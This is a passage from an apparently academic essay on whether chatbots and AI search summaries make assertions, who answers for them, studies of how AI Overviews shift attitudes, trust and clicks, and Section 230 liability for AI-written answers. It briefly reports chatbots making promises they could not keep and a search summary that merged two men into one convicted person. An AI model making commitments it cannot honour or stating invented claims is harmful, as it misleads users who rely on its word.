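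Nickel suggests that machines speak "to a substantial degree". Green and Michel reply that asserting is like betting or promising, which a person either does or doesn't do. Williams and Bayne answer that children learn to assert gradually, much as they learn to walk. Both points may be right, since someone can learn to bet gradually even though each bet is either made or not. But the patient is asking about one sentence, and a theory of how abilities develop doesn't show whether anyone was committed to that sentence.

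In *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, Sambrotta (2026) rejects the comparison with children altogether. Children learn the norms for giving reasons because other people treat them as answerable for what they say. Sambrotta thinks models learn which words tend to occur together, and that improving at this doesn't bring them closer to taking on commitments. Sambrotta calls their outputs "degenerate speech acts", which have the form of assertions without the commitment.

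Marsili's two liabilities help show what the patient could gain from proto-assertion. If she asks "How do you know?", a chatbot can give reasons or take the claim back, which is much of what discursive responsibility requires. But she can't usefully blame it, and its reasons may be no better supported than the original answer. Williams and Bayne explain why arguing with a chatbot seems so much like arguing with a speaker, but they don't hold anyone else accountable for what it says.

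### Playing along with a speaker

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, explains the same resemblance without giving the chatbot any part of a speaker's role. The argument begins with theories of how words get their meaning:

1. Leading theories hold that words are meaningful only if whoever produces them has communicative intentions, follows linguistic conventions, or stands in the right causal relation to earlier uses of the words.
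2. Current chatbots don't meet these conditions.
3. So their outputs are literally meaningless.
4. Yet people learn from these outputs, and most users aren't deluded about what produced them.
5. The best explanation is that users make believe that a speaker produced the text.

Mallory argues that users treat a chatbot's text as a prop in a game where a character is talking to them, just as a theatre audience can imagine that Brutus is stabbing Caesar with a dagger even if the actor is holding a banana. Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the early chatbot ELIZA, was startled when his secretary asked him to leave the room while she typed to it, and took this as a sign of delusion. Mallory thinks she may have been no more deluded than someone who cries at a play.

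People can also use such games to learn about the real world. Someone who hears that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot learns roughly where it is, without believing that Italy is a boot. Mallory's closest comparison is a pocket calculator, which knows nothing about numbers. People read the marks on its screen as an answer, and they can rely on that answer because the marks consistently match the correct sums.

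The third premise is the most vulnerable. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) argues that a chatbot's sentences have their ordinary, conventional meaning even though the chatbot means nothing by them. If that is right, the patient can understand "usually reversible" without any make-believe. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless*, by Hattiangadi and a co-author, takes the opposite view.

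Mallory might reply that conventional meaning isn't enough to explain why people treat the text as an answer. If cracks in a rock happened to spell "usually reversible", the patient could read the words but wouldn't take them as advice about her drug. That seems right, but the make-believe may not be needed here either. The patient could rely on the text because she thinks the company has built a system that usually gets such things right.

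Within the game of make-believe, the character owes the patient an explanation, and the chatbot will produce one if she asks. Outside the game, she is like someone with a faulty thermometer. She can ask the maker why it went wrong, but nobody has told her anything that they now have to justify. This account fits Moffatt's case poorly, because Moffatt wanted to know what terms a company was offering and spent money relying on the reply. Mallory doesn't suggest that an airline could excuse itself by calling the exchange make-believe, but the account needs something more to explain why the airline can't.

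### Commitments that nobody holds

Löhr thinks neither the chatbot nor the company can fill the role of speaker. The argument builds on the responsibility gap, a concept Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004 for harm done by machines that learn. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to traffic in an office building leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could neither predict nor control what the lift had learned to do, so it seems unfair to blame the manufacturer, and there is nobody else to blame.

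Löhr argues that chatbots open a gap of a more personal kind:

1. A speaker who asserts or promises something normally owes it to a particular hearer to speak the truth or keep the promise.
2. People can't make sense of what advanced chatbots produce without treating it as assertions and promises.
3. A chatbot doesn't seem capable of owing anyone anything.
4. The company doesn't owe it either, because it can't predict or control most of the chatbot's individual sentences.
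5. So nobody holds the obligations that these sentences seem to create.

Löhr imagines "Alexa 2.0", a household assistant that needs about a year to adapt to its owner. If the owner orders chocolate through it and receives socks, Amazon owes an apology. But if the assistant wrongly says that the sun is shining, Löhr thinks it would be inappropriate to hold Amazon responsible, since Amazon sold a product that was still learning. People must either extend the notion of responsibility to some chatbots, which Löhr prefers, or conclude that chatbots don't really speak, which would leave no words for what they do.

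Promises are the clearest examples of commitments that no one holds. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examined conversations from 2023 and 2024 with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that had no tools, and so couldn't do anything after the conversation ended. An automatic check flagged 2.7 promises per 1,000 replies as ones the assistant had no means of keeping. Most were false alarms, such as promises in stories or emails that users had asked for. People reviewed 49 of the flagged promises and confirmed only seven, which lowers the estimate to about 0.4 per 1,000. These models are long out of date.

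Löhr's fourth premise is doubtful for search. Google can't predict every sentence in its AI Overviews, but it decides which kinds of questions get one and can measure how often the answers are wrong. An answer about hair loss also doesn't come from a device that has spent months adapting to one household, so the company can't ask the patient to wait while the system learns.

Löhr would probably say that this makes the company responsible for a product, not that it owes a particular listener the truth. The patient who was told that her hair would usually grow back wants whoever told her to justify it to her. But Rivers held that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care as its customer, so a company can also have an obligation to a particular person. Löhr also accepts the proxy view for Amazon orders placed through Alexa, and an enquiry about an airline's own fares seems close to that. If there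 is a gap, it is more likely to arise when a company's system answers questions on subjects on which the company has no position of its own.

For the hair-loss answer, the search company still looks like the best candidate for who made the assertion. It chose to answer the question, showed the answer under its own name, and can correct the sentence before someone else relies on it. It may have no reasons to give for "usually reversible", but it can take the claim back and explain how its system produced the sentence.

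### Can a claim carry a mark if the model can't vouch for it?

A search company could have its system mark some claims as ones the company vouches for and others as ones it only relays. These marks could be useful even if a model can't be committed to anything, because the company could stand behind them. A punch stamps the hallmark on a silver spoon, but the assay office that tested the metal answers for the result. The company could likewise decide which checks a claim must pass before the system marks it as vouched for, and answer for any such claim that turns out to be false.

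This would also make the proxy view more plausible for search. A company could credibly stand behind the claims that pass its checks, though not behind everything its system might write. *Upholding Epistemic Agency* (Jülich 2026) proposes a strict rule of this sort for high-stakes subjects. A system could assert a claim only with a certificate, open to inspection, that shows what entitles it to do so. Otherwise it would have to answer "Undetermined".

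A mark showing that the company vouches for a sentence would mean much less if the model generated it along with the rest of the text, because a model can write "verified" when nobody has checked the claim. The mark might still be useful if it proved reliable, as a gauge is, but nobody would be vouching for the sentence. The company could also still be liable for sentences without the mark. Air Canada had to pay damages over its chatbot's answer, even though it had never marked that answer as one it vouched for.

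## What users take the system to endorse

A patient who reads that her hair loss is "usually reversible" may think that the search company vouches for this, or that it is only passing on what some page contains. Her interpretation affects whether she opens the cited page and whom she complains to if her hair doesn't grow back, though it doesn't settle what the company has asserted. A company that knows how people read its answers also can't easily claim later that it meant something weaker.

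Perceived endorsement is a user's belief that the system or its maker stands behind a claim it shows. Researchers have seldom asked about it directly. They have mostly measured four other things, which are easy to confuse with it and with one another:

| What researchers measure | What it would mean for the patient | Why it can occur without perceived endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | She worries less about the drug than before | The answer may have changed her mind without her thinking about who was speaking |
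| Trust in the answer | She rates the answer as accurate | She may trust it as she would trust a thermometer |
| Checking | She opens the cited trial, or doesn't | She may skip the link because she is in a hurry |
| Blame | She holds the company responsible for the error | She may blame it for a careless product, not for a false claim |

Blame is the best of the four kinds of evidence about what users take the system to endorse, because being open to blame is one of the two liabilities an asserter takes on under Marsili's definition. However, most of the research is about the other three, which are persuasion, trust and clicks.

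### How far a biased ranking shifts votes

The best-known evidence that search results change minds predates AI Overviews. In 2015, the psychologist Robert Epstein and his colleague Ronald Robertson published five experiments with 4,556 people in the United States and India. Participants read a short introduction to the candidates in an election and said whom they would vote for. They then researched the candidates on an imitation search engine and chose again. All groups could read the same pages, but the researchers put the pages favouring one candidate first for some groups. In four of the experiments, Americans chose between two Australian politicians they hardly knew. In the fifth, Indian voters chose among three candidates shortly before a real election. Epstein's group later summed up the result in *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* as a shift in the preferences of 20% to 80% of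 undecided voters.

The computer scientist Katharina Zweig argues in *Watching the watchers* that these percentages greatly exaggerate the effect. They depend on a measure called vote manipulation power, or VMP, which Epstein and Robertson calculated like this in their first experiment:

1. In a group of 34 people whose ranking favoured candidate A, support for A rose from 8 people to 22.
2. In another group of 34, whose ranking favoured candidate B, support for B rose from 23 people to 24.
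3. Together, the favoured candidates had 8 + 23 = 31 supporters before the search and 22 + 24 = 46 after it.
4. VMP is the increase divided by the starting number: (46 − 31) / 31 ≈ 48%.

The favoured candidates gained 15 votes from 68 people, though a reader could easily think the rankings swayed nearly half of the voters. Candidate A received 14 of those 15 votes. Zweig objects that it makes no sense to add up the gains of rivals, because anyone who rigged a real search engine could favour only one candidate.

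In the Indian experiment, the top-ranked candidate gained between 2% and 4% of the voters in each group, which is 10.6% on the study's measure. According to Zweig, the 20% in the summary appears only after leaving out people who turned against the top-ranked candidate. The 80% comes from one of many subgroups the researchers examined, and with enough subgroups, one is likely to show a large effect by chance. Zweig still accepts that the order of results influences votes, especially among people who know little about the candidates.

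Even a large shift wouldn't show that participants took the search engine to endorse a candidate, since they may have just read more pages in that candidate's favour. A behavioural study in *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024) supports this explanation. The researchers randomly gave people a strongly or weakly biased order of results and measured how far their opinions shifted. The bias predicted the shift only when people clicked through to the articles. This is some evidence against Narayanan and De Cremer's view that searchers treat the order as testimony, because a recommendation should have some effect even on people who see it but don't open the articles. They could reply that the order makes people more willing to believe a page once they have opened it, which this study didn't test.

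### A verdict in a box

Search engines showed short answers in boxes above their links long before language models wrote them. Epstein and colleagues (2022), in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, tested the effect of adding such a box to a list of results. They gave 421 American voters up to 15 minutes to research the 2010 Australian election, between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, on an imitation of Google that used real results and web pages. Everyone saw a ranking that favoured one candidate, and about half of them also saw a box with the same bias. After the search, the number of people who said they would vote for the favoured candidate rose by 44.1% without the box and 48.7% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who saw the box clicked on fewer results, 3.35 on average against 4.25.

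In a second experiment, with 177 people, pages favouring Gillard alternated with pages favouring Abbott, so only the box was biased. VMP among the 119 people who saw a box was 38.6%.

This figure needs the same care as those from 2015. If Epstein and colleagues calculated it in the same way, it is the growth in support for the favoured candidates. If about half of the 119 people already preferred the candidate in their box, that is a net gain of about 23 votes, or 19% of the group. Support shifted among the 58 people who saw no box too, with Gillard's share rising from 41% to 52%, although in a group that small the change could be chance.

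The boxes were also much blunter than anything a real search engine would probably show. One began "Julia Gillard is the better candidate" and supported this with a couple of phrases from a web page, but contained almost no information about her. So participants' ratings of how likeable and trustworthy the candidates were did not change significantly in favour of the candidate in the box, even though their votes did. They seem to have accepted the box's verdict without learning any reasons for it, which is closer to taking somebody's word than anything participants did in the ranking experiments. Still, they were choosing between two foreign politicians in an election that was long over, and with nothing at stake, even a weak hint might sway them.

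Participants who noticed the bias were swayed more than the rest in one experiment and less in the other. Where the ranking was biased and there was no box, VMP was 68.8% among those who noticed and 39.5% among those who didn't. *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?*, a later paper from Epstein's group, describes the same pattern in a 2015 experiment across all 50 US states, where the 8.6% of people who recognised the bias shifted further than the others. The suggested explanation is excessive faith in computers. When only the box was biased, the pattern reversed, with a VMP of 12.5% among those who noticed and 44.4% among those who didn't.

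A simpler explanation than faith in computers may be that people mostly discover a ranking is biased by reading several pages that take the same side, and those pages also give them arguments for that side. Someone who notices bias in a boxed answer has noticed only that it contains an opinion, which they can discount. If so, some readers do treat a boxed answer as coming from a speaker with a position. But only 23 people who saw a box in the second experiment reported bias, so the contrast is weak evidence at most.

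### AI summaries on disputed subjects

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) ran a better-controlled test with answers written by a language model. In April 2025 they showed 2,004 American adults a mock search results page about raw milk, fluoride in drinking water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had twelve invented results in random order, of which four emphasised benefits, four emphasised harms and four were neutral.

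For about four-fifths of the participants, the page also had an AI summary of around 100 words, either at the top or in the middle. The researchers had told the model to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms, and to use nothing except the twelve results. The summary therefore contained no facts that people without it couldn't find on the same page. Participants then answered questions on six-point scales. The table shows how far a summary moved the average answer towards its own stance, compared with the page without one:

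| Outcome | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the product | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Intention to use it | 0.15 (could be chance) | 0.35 |
| Views on restricting it | 0.06 (could be chance) | 0.34 |

The shifts in attitude are modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation, but they followed a single look at a page. Attitudes also moved further when the summary was at the top, although position made no clear difference to intentions or views on policy. Participants couldn't open any of the results, so only the text on the page could have persuaded them. A summary of the benefits was persuasive because it left out four results about harms that were visible beside it. People apparently trusted the summary to reflect a weighing of the results, which is one of the commitments that come with a written answer. But they may just have remembered its points better because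 it was shorter and clearer.

Xu, Dash and colleagues also asked people how far they trusted the summary to be accurate. Reported trust did not vary with the summary's stance or position, even though moving the summary to the top changed attitudes. Measuring only trust would therefore have missed the effect of position. Without the trust measure, a researcher might have attributed that effect to trust. They did not ask participants whether the search company agreed with the summary.

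Another experiment, *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (August 2026), randomly assigned participants to AI search responses for or against ranked-choice voting, in which voters number the candidates in order of preference. The responses were either neutral or highly flattering in tone. Their slant strongly affected participants' attitudes, and flattery had a smaller, separate effect. Both effects were weaker among people who had already encountered ranked-choice voting. Xu, Dash and colleagues had likewise found that the summaries of benefits had more effect on people who knew less about the subject.

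The two studies had conflicting results on trust. People who trusted AI more were generally easier to persuade in the experiment on food and fluoride, but in the one on voting, prior trust in AI made people less susceptible to slanted information. Differences in the subject or in the questions about trust could explain this. In the voting experiment, people were more susceptible if they believed in the "machine heuristic", the rule of thumb that machines are more objective than people.

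That finding makes persuasion doubtful evidence that users think the system endorses its answers. Someone may accept an answer because they think machines have no opinions, and so treat it as an instrument reading rather than the view of a company with interests. That person would be easily persuaded but perceive no endorsement. A sceptic might see every AI Overview as Google's official position and still not believe any of them.

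### Trust in a label and in a link

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) asked a representative sample of 4,927 US adults to rate answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. Some participants saw the answers presented as AI search, and others saw the same text presented as ordinary search. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy the text was, and how willing they would be to share it with a friend.

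On average, people trusted the text less and were less willing to share it when they thought AI had written it. The drop in trust is the less certain result, because it was the only one whose statistical significance changed when Li and Aral checked their findings by another method. Willingness to share is perhaps the more interesting measure, because someone who shares an answer with a friend stakes some of their own reputation on it.

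Both groups in this experiment read the same text under different labels, so the experiment doesn't show whether people trust a written answer less than a page of links. But it makes it unlikely that readers trust a claim more merely because an AI system states it. The difference in trust between the labels may shrink as people get used to AI answers, since frequent users of AI search trusted them more.

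Li and Aral then varied the design of the AI answers. Adding reference links raised trust and willingness to share equally whether the links were correct or were broken, invalid or made up. The increase was clear for only three of the nine questions, on inflation, civilian oversight of the police and jobs lost to AI. It was larger among people without a college degree. Colouring passages to show the model's uncertainty lowered trust.

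*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 303 participants each typed ten questions of their own into a website in March 2024. They rated how much they trusted GPT-4's answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences, on a scale from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. For some of those who saw citations, the researchers linked them to pages picked at random from other people's questions, so an answer about the Moon might cite a page about tax.

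In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, answers with citations earned more trust than answers without any, even when the citations were random. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Random citations raised trust less than relevant ones, whereas Li and Aral found no difference between good and bad links. The different kinds of bad link may explain the different results. Ding's participants could see a page's address by moving the mouse over its number, and an address about tax under an answer about the Moon is easier to recognize as wrong than a made-up address, which can look plausible.

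Both experiments show that a link can make people trust a sentence it doesn't support, but they don't establish who readers think is vouching for the sentence. Ding and colleagues suggest that a citation works as a sign that some source endorses the text. If so, part of the extra trust comes from readers believing that the cited page, rather than the AI company, endorses the sentence. They would take "hair loss is usually reversible", followed by a link to a clinic, as the clinic's claim. On the commitment account, a bare citation leaves the company answerable for the sentence, so these readers would hold the company less responsible than it is and the clinic more responsible than it is.

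### How often anyone checks

Even people who knew they were in a study and were rating their trust rarely looked at the citations. Ding and colleagues recorded a check on 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%), although 42% of the people shown citations checked at least once. Just moving the mouse over a citation number counted as a check. Checked answers received lower ratings, which Ding and colleagues see as support for the philosopher Annette Baier's theory that trusting people partly consists in not monitoring them. The figures don't show whether doubt led people to check or the address they found made them doubt.

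Li and Aral's participants showed nearly the reverse pattern. Those with more trust in AI answers clicked on more of the links but spent less time on the task. People can evidently click out of suspicion in one setting and interest in another, so a low click rate doesn't by itself show that they trust an answer.

Users check even less often outside the laboratory. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the March 2025 browsing of 900 American adults who had agreed to let the Pew Research Center record it. About 18% of their searches produced an AI Overview.

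| What people did next | Page with an AI Overview | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on a source cited in the overview | 1% of visits | – |
| Clicked on an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The differences remained after the researchers allowed for the length and type of query and for each person's habits, but the researchers can't establish what caused the differences. The 1% figure may also be slightly off, because Pew collected the results pages in April, some weeks after the searches, and counted clicks on only the first three sources in each overview.

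An experiment by Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, shows that AI Overviews cause people to click on fewer links to outside websites. In January 2026 they had 1,065 Americans install a browser extension for two weeks. Google worked as usual for 396 of them. For another 374, the extension hid every AI Overview and moved the links up to fill the gap. About 42% of searches triggered an overview. On those searches, people made an average of 0.38 clicks to outside websites when they saw the overview and 0.61 when the extension hid it. They clicked on no outside link in 72% of these searches when the overview was shown and 54% when it was hidden. The groups hardly differed on searches that triggered no overview, as we would expect if the overviews caused the difference.

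The effect came almost entirely from overviews at the top of the page. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen put the fall in clicks at 39.8% and the rise in searches without a click at 34.5%. They also report that links inside the overviews received about 8% of all clicks. Pew's figure of 1% is lower because it is a share of visits, most of which led to no click at all. Of the visits in which users clicked a link on a page with an overview, roughly one in nine led to a cited source, which is close to Agarwal and Sen's figure.

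The extension sent the remaining 295 people to AI Mode, Google's conversational search, and many uninstalled the extension or found ways around it. Those who stayed clicked through to websites even less, but they were presumably the ones who liked AI Mode best.

Most readers, then, see the claim only in the overview. That makes the overview's wording more important, because few readers will have the source open to catch a mistake. But reading only the overview doesn't show that readers take Google to vouch for the text. Many searches are about things that don't matter much, and even on pages without an overview, Pew's panel clicked on a result in only 15% of visits.

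Another result suggests that many people have no settled view of what the system endorses. After the two weeks, over 95% of participants in both main groups said they had noticed no change to their search pages or weren't sure. People without overviews found searching just as easy and rated the results just as highly. If they had relied on the overview as they would on an adviser, more of them would surely have missed it.

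### Whom people hold responsible

Evidence on blame comes mainly from a survey of about 2,000 UK adults that the BBC published in 2025, with the polling company Ipsos. It concerned news, and asked about errors that AI systems make when they summarise it. Ponsford (2025), in *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong*, quotes the BBC's figures:

- 36% said that AI providers should ensure that the answers are accurate and of good quality.
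- 31% said that the government or regulators should set and enforce the rules.
- 23% said that news providers should carry responsibility for content associated with their name, even when the AI summary caused the error.

Respondents were saying who ought to prevent errors, not who made the false claim, so the 36% doesn't show how many people think an AI company stands behind its answers. Nearly as many named the government or regulators, presumably without thinking that a regulator had claimed Luigi Mangione shot himself. A person can likewise want a water company to keep the water clean without thinking that the company asserts anything by supplying it.

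The answers about news providers are more revealing, because a news organisation has no control over how somebody else's model summarises its reports. If people still hold it responsible, that is probably because its name is on the claim. In the same survey, 35% "instinctively" agreed that the news source should be held responsible for errors in AI-generated news. The gap between this figure and the 23% shows how much the answers depend on the wording and on how long people think about it. Ipsos' *AI Grows Up* concludes that an error can reduce confidence in the outlet named beside it as well as in the technology.

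Some of these people may have assumed that the outlet had approved the summary or sold its articles to the AI company, in which case it would deserve part of the blame. Others probably mistook the summary for the outlet's own report, as readers could with Apple's false BBC headlines. They do see the summary as endorsed, but by the wrong party. This fits the experiments on citations. Putting a name next to a claim makes people trust the claim, and if it proves false, some of them blame the named party even if that party never made the claim.

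### Lists against answers

Only Epstein and colleagues measured the effects of a list and an answer on the same scale. A ranking of thirty results that consistently favoured one candidate produced a VMP of 44.1%, and a box of a few sentences above a balanced list produced 38.6%. The figures come from separate experiments, and the measure's faults affect both. Even so, it is striking that a few sentences had an effect anywhere near that of a whole ranking.

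Lists of links and AI summaries also seem to persuade people in different ways. A biased list works largely through the pages people open, where they read an argument under its author's name, so anyone it misleads can usually blame the person who made the false claim. The AI summaries in the experiment by Xu, Dash and colleagues changed attitudes even though participants couldn't open any pages. Someone misled by an AI Overview has usually read only Google's text and perhaps the name of a source they didn't visit. They would naturally complain to Google, whether or not they thought at the time that it endorsed the claim.

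It is still an open question whether people blame a search company more for a false answer than for a false result, but a simple experiment could test this. A researcher could collect blame ratings, as Mahr and Csibra did, for the claim that hair loss is usually reversible. Some participants would see the claim as a snippet under a clinic's name, and others would see it as a sentence in a written answer with a link to the clinic. All of them would then learn that the claim was false and rate how much they blamed the search company and how much they blamed the clinic. If the company received more blame for the answer than for the snippet, that would be good evidence that readers take the company to stand behind what its system writes. If the clinic received most of the blame in both cases, readers would be treating a linked sentence as a quotation, even when the clinic had never made the claim.

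## Section 230 and whether a written answer is the company's own content

A search company sued in the United States over a false claim on its results page usually wins without having to show that it did nothing wrong. Under Section 230, a provision of a 1996 law, courts dismiss most suits that would hold an online service liable for content somebody else provided. Google has relied on it for years to defend its lists of links. It is much less clear that Section 230 protects an AI Overview, because Google's own system wrote the text. American judges have ruled in several cases about AI-written text, but they decided most of them on other grounds.

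### What the law protects

Congress passed Section 230 partly in response to a 1995 New York ruling against Prodigy, an early online service. Because Prodigy removed offensive posts from its message boards, the court treated it as a publisher, like a newspaper, that could be liable for a libel it had left up. Companies that never looked at what their users wrote faced less risk. Congress wanted services to be able to moderate without becoming liable for what they missed.

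Under the law's main clause, nobody may treat a service as "the publisher or speaker" of information "provided by another information content provider". An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. A company can therefore lose its protection for a text that somebody else mostly wrote if the company is partly responsible for creating or developing that text.

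Google plainly runs an online service, and a libel claim treats it as a publisher. A dispute over an AI Overview would therefore mostly concern where the information came from, which is a different question from who asserted it. In *Jones v. Dirty World* (2014), a trial court had held the owner of a gossip website liable partly because he had adopted his users' posts by selecting them and adding approving comments. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit reversed the decision, holding that a person doesn't become responsible for creating a post by adopting it afterwards. A website owner can vouch for a user's post and keep the protection for that post, though not for any libel in the owner's own comments. If a company helped to write a text, it can lose protection for it even if it never vouched for it.

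The protection also doesn't depend on what the company knew. Under *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), which most courts follow, a service keeps it even after someone complains that a post is false.

### Contributing to what makes a text unlawful

A service adds something to almost everything it shows, even if only a font, so courts need a way to tell when it has helped develop the content. Many use the material-contribution test, under which a service loses protection if it contributed materially to what is allegedly unlawful about the content.

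The leading case, decided in 2008 by the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, concerned Roommates.com, a website for people looking for roommates. As the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explains, Section 230 protected the site for an open text box in which users described the roommate they wanted, even if some of them wrote something discriminatory. It did not protect the site for search and email systems that the site had designed to limit listings by sex, sexual orientation and the presence of children. A website can still win without this protection, as Roommates.com did in 2012, when the same court interpreted the housing laws as not covering the choice of a roommate.

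The 2008 judgment also gives an example that fits search well. An editor who corrects the spelling in a user's message keeps the protection, but an editor who deletes "not" from "[Name] did not steal the artwork" loses it, because that edit turns an innocent message into a libel.

A search snippet can do something similar by accident. Colin O'Kroley searched Google for his own name and found an entry in which "indecency with a child" appeared just before "Colin O'Kroley v Pringle". Google's program had taken the passage from a list of Texas court cases, where O'Kroley's unrelated case followed one about indecency with a child. He sued, and in *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016) the Sixth Circuit ruled for Google. The court, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, said Google had performed "some automated editorial acts", such as removing spaces, but these did not materially contribute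 to anything defamatory in the content.

The outcome may be right, but this reason for it is hard to accept. Nothing in the Texas document linked O'Kroley to a sexual offence. If the entry suggested such a link, the suggestion came from how Google cut the text, much as the libel in the earlier example came from deleting "not". The snippet was visibly a fragment and linked to the full list, so a sensible reader arguably wouldn't have drawn any conclusion from it. That would be a good reason to find that the entry wasn't defamatory, but it doesn't explain how someone other than Google could have provided the suggestion.

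In a similar early suit, this time over a written answer, the aerospace specialist Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft in 2023 because its search engine Bing had answered a search for his name with a summary that mixed facts about him with facts about a man with a similar name who had pleaded guilty to seditious conspiracy. Both sets of facts had genuine sources, but the summary presented them in connected sentences as the life of one man, with no visible gap to warn readers that the subject had changed. The case went to arbitration, so no court ruled on whether the summary was Microsoft's own content.

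### The argument for protection, and the word "digest"

Defenders of AI companies can argue as follows:

1. Section 230 covers companies that provide tools to "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content".
2. A system that retrieves web pages and condenses them into an answer is such a tool.
3. All its material comes from other people, who wrote the retrieved pages, the training text and the query.
4. It handles every query by the same process, and courts have held that neutral processes of this kind don't develop content.
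5. So a libel in the answer is still information that somebody else provided.

The fourth step has support in older cases. Two federal trial courts protected search engines from claims over autocomplete, the feature that suggests search terms. They reasoned that a suggestion, such as a person's name followed by a drug's name, only showed that other people had connected the two. A language model also predicts likely words. The law professor Jess Miers made the best-known case for protection in 2023, arguing that ChatGPT "is entirely driven by third-party input".

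The first two steps depend on what "digest" means. If it means "summarise", the wording Congress chose in 1996 seems to describe AI Overviews, which Google launched to the American public in 2024. But to digest something can also mean to process it. In 1996 the word was familiar online from mailing lists, whose "digests" bundled a day's messages into one email without rewriting them.

The place of the word "digest" in the statute matters more than its dictionary meaning, because it appears in the definition of the companies that can claim protection. A company that makes a digesting tool counts as a service under the law, just as a message board does, but it must still show that the information came from someone else. Defenders of protection can reply that Congress would be unlikely to list digesting if the resulting digest were never protected. The same definition also lists tools that "translate"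 content, which suggests that rewording a claim doesn't by itself make it new information. A faithful machine translation of a libel contains none of the author's words, but it would be odd to say that the author hadn't provided the accusation.

At the oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* in February 2023, US Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch remarked that AI now generates poetry and polemics, which would be content that "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting", and that this is not protected. The case was brought by the family of a student whom terrorists had murdered in Paris in 2015, who sued Google because YouTube had recommended Islamic State videos. Gorsuch was asking counsel to assume the point so that he could ask about recommendations, and a comment at a hearing isn't law, although people often cite this one as a sign that AI companies would lose. His examples also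 leave the hard case open, because a poem clearly goes beyond digesting but a summary of three web pages may not. The Court decided the case that May without interpreting Section 230.

### The argument against protection

The opposing argument starts from the definition of a content provider:

1. A company has no protection for information that it is even partly responsible for creating or developing.
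2. The company built, trained and runs the model that composes the answer.
3. If the answer contains a claim that no source makes, nobody else provided that claim.
4. In such a case the invented claim is what makes the answer unlawful, so the company has contributed materially to the illegality.
5. So the company is a content provider for the answer and has no protection.

Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a Republican congressman, takes this side. *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (Brown, 2026) quotes his 2023 prediction that when ChatGPT creates unlawful content, "Section 230 will not be a defense". Cox's later opinion doesn't bind a court, but it weakens the suggestion that Congress had AI summaries in mind. Miers has also moved toward this side, and in Brown's article describes chatbots as "tightly controlled" systems that express their developers' editorial framing, which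 makes the developers at least partial creators of the text.

A company could reply to the second step that it can't predict what its model will write, so the model is the content provider and the company merely hosts it. Air Canada seemed to take a similar view of its chatbot. The law professor Eugene Volokh objects that this argument would leave a libelled person with no one to sue, since a model has no money and no legal existence. Section 230 protects a service because the victim can usually still sue whoever wrote the post.

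The argument is strongest where the model has made something up, as with "usually reversible" in the hair-loss answer, which appeared on none of the retrieved pages. A defender could still say that the model learned the claim from other people's pages in training, which is believable for a common medical fact but not for an invented crime attributed to a named person. For a faithful summary, the third and fourth steps fail, so opponents have to rely on the second, that composing new sentences is enough, and the examples of translation and spelling corrections suggest that it isn't.

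Suppose a former employee has written in a blog post that Jones stole from the till, and Jones sues the search company. The reasoning so far gives roughly these results:

| What the company shows | Who supplied the damaging claim | Is it protected? |
|---|---|---|
| A link with an accurate snippet | The employee | Almost certainly |
| "A former employee says that Jones stole from the till" | The employee, in the model's words | Probably |
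| "Jones stole from the till", with a link to the post | The employee, though the model dropped the attribution | Uncertain |
| "A court convicted Jones of theft" | The model | Probably not |
| An account of Jones's career that includes another Jones's conviction | The model, by joining two true reports | Probably not, although *O'Kroley* helps the company |

The law departs furthest from the account of assertion in the third row. By dropping "a former employee says", the system goes from relaying the accusation to vouching for it. But libel law already treats a person who repeats an accusation much like the person who first made it. The company could therefore argue that dropping those words added little to the illegality, and that the employee still provided everything harmful. A judge might disagree, because a flat statement is more damaging than a report of one person's word. If the judge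 accepted the argument, Section 230 would protect the company even for a claim it had vouched for, as long as it hadn't invented the claim.

The Congressional Research Service also expected results to vary by case. It quotes scholars who place AI products on a spectrum from a retrieval search engine, which Section 230 is more likely to cover, to a "creative engine", which it is less likely to cover. A single overview can contain sentences from both ends of that spectrum.

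### The split over recommendations

Appeals courts disagree about whether a platform's choice of what to show someone next, a simpler act than writing, is the platform's own content. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a ten-year-old girl had died after imitating a dangerous challenge in a video that TikTok recommended to her. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, let her mother's suit go ahead. It relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a Supreme Court decision from the same summer that treated a platform's selection and arrangement of posts as expression the First Amendment can protect. The Third Circuit reasoned that if the arrangement is the platform's own expression, it can't also be information provided by another.

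This reasoning is awkward for search companies, which have defended their rankings as protected opinion. But in a footnote, the court suggested that the result might have been different if the girl had found the video through TikTok's search function, because the app would then have acted more like a repository of other people's videos than a promoter of them.

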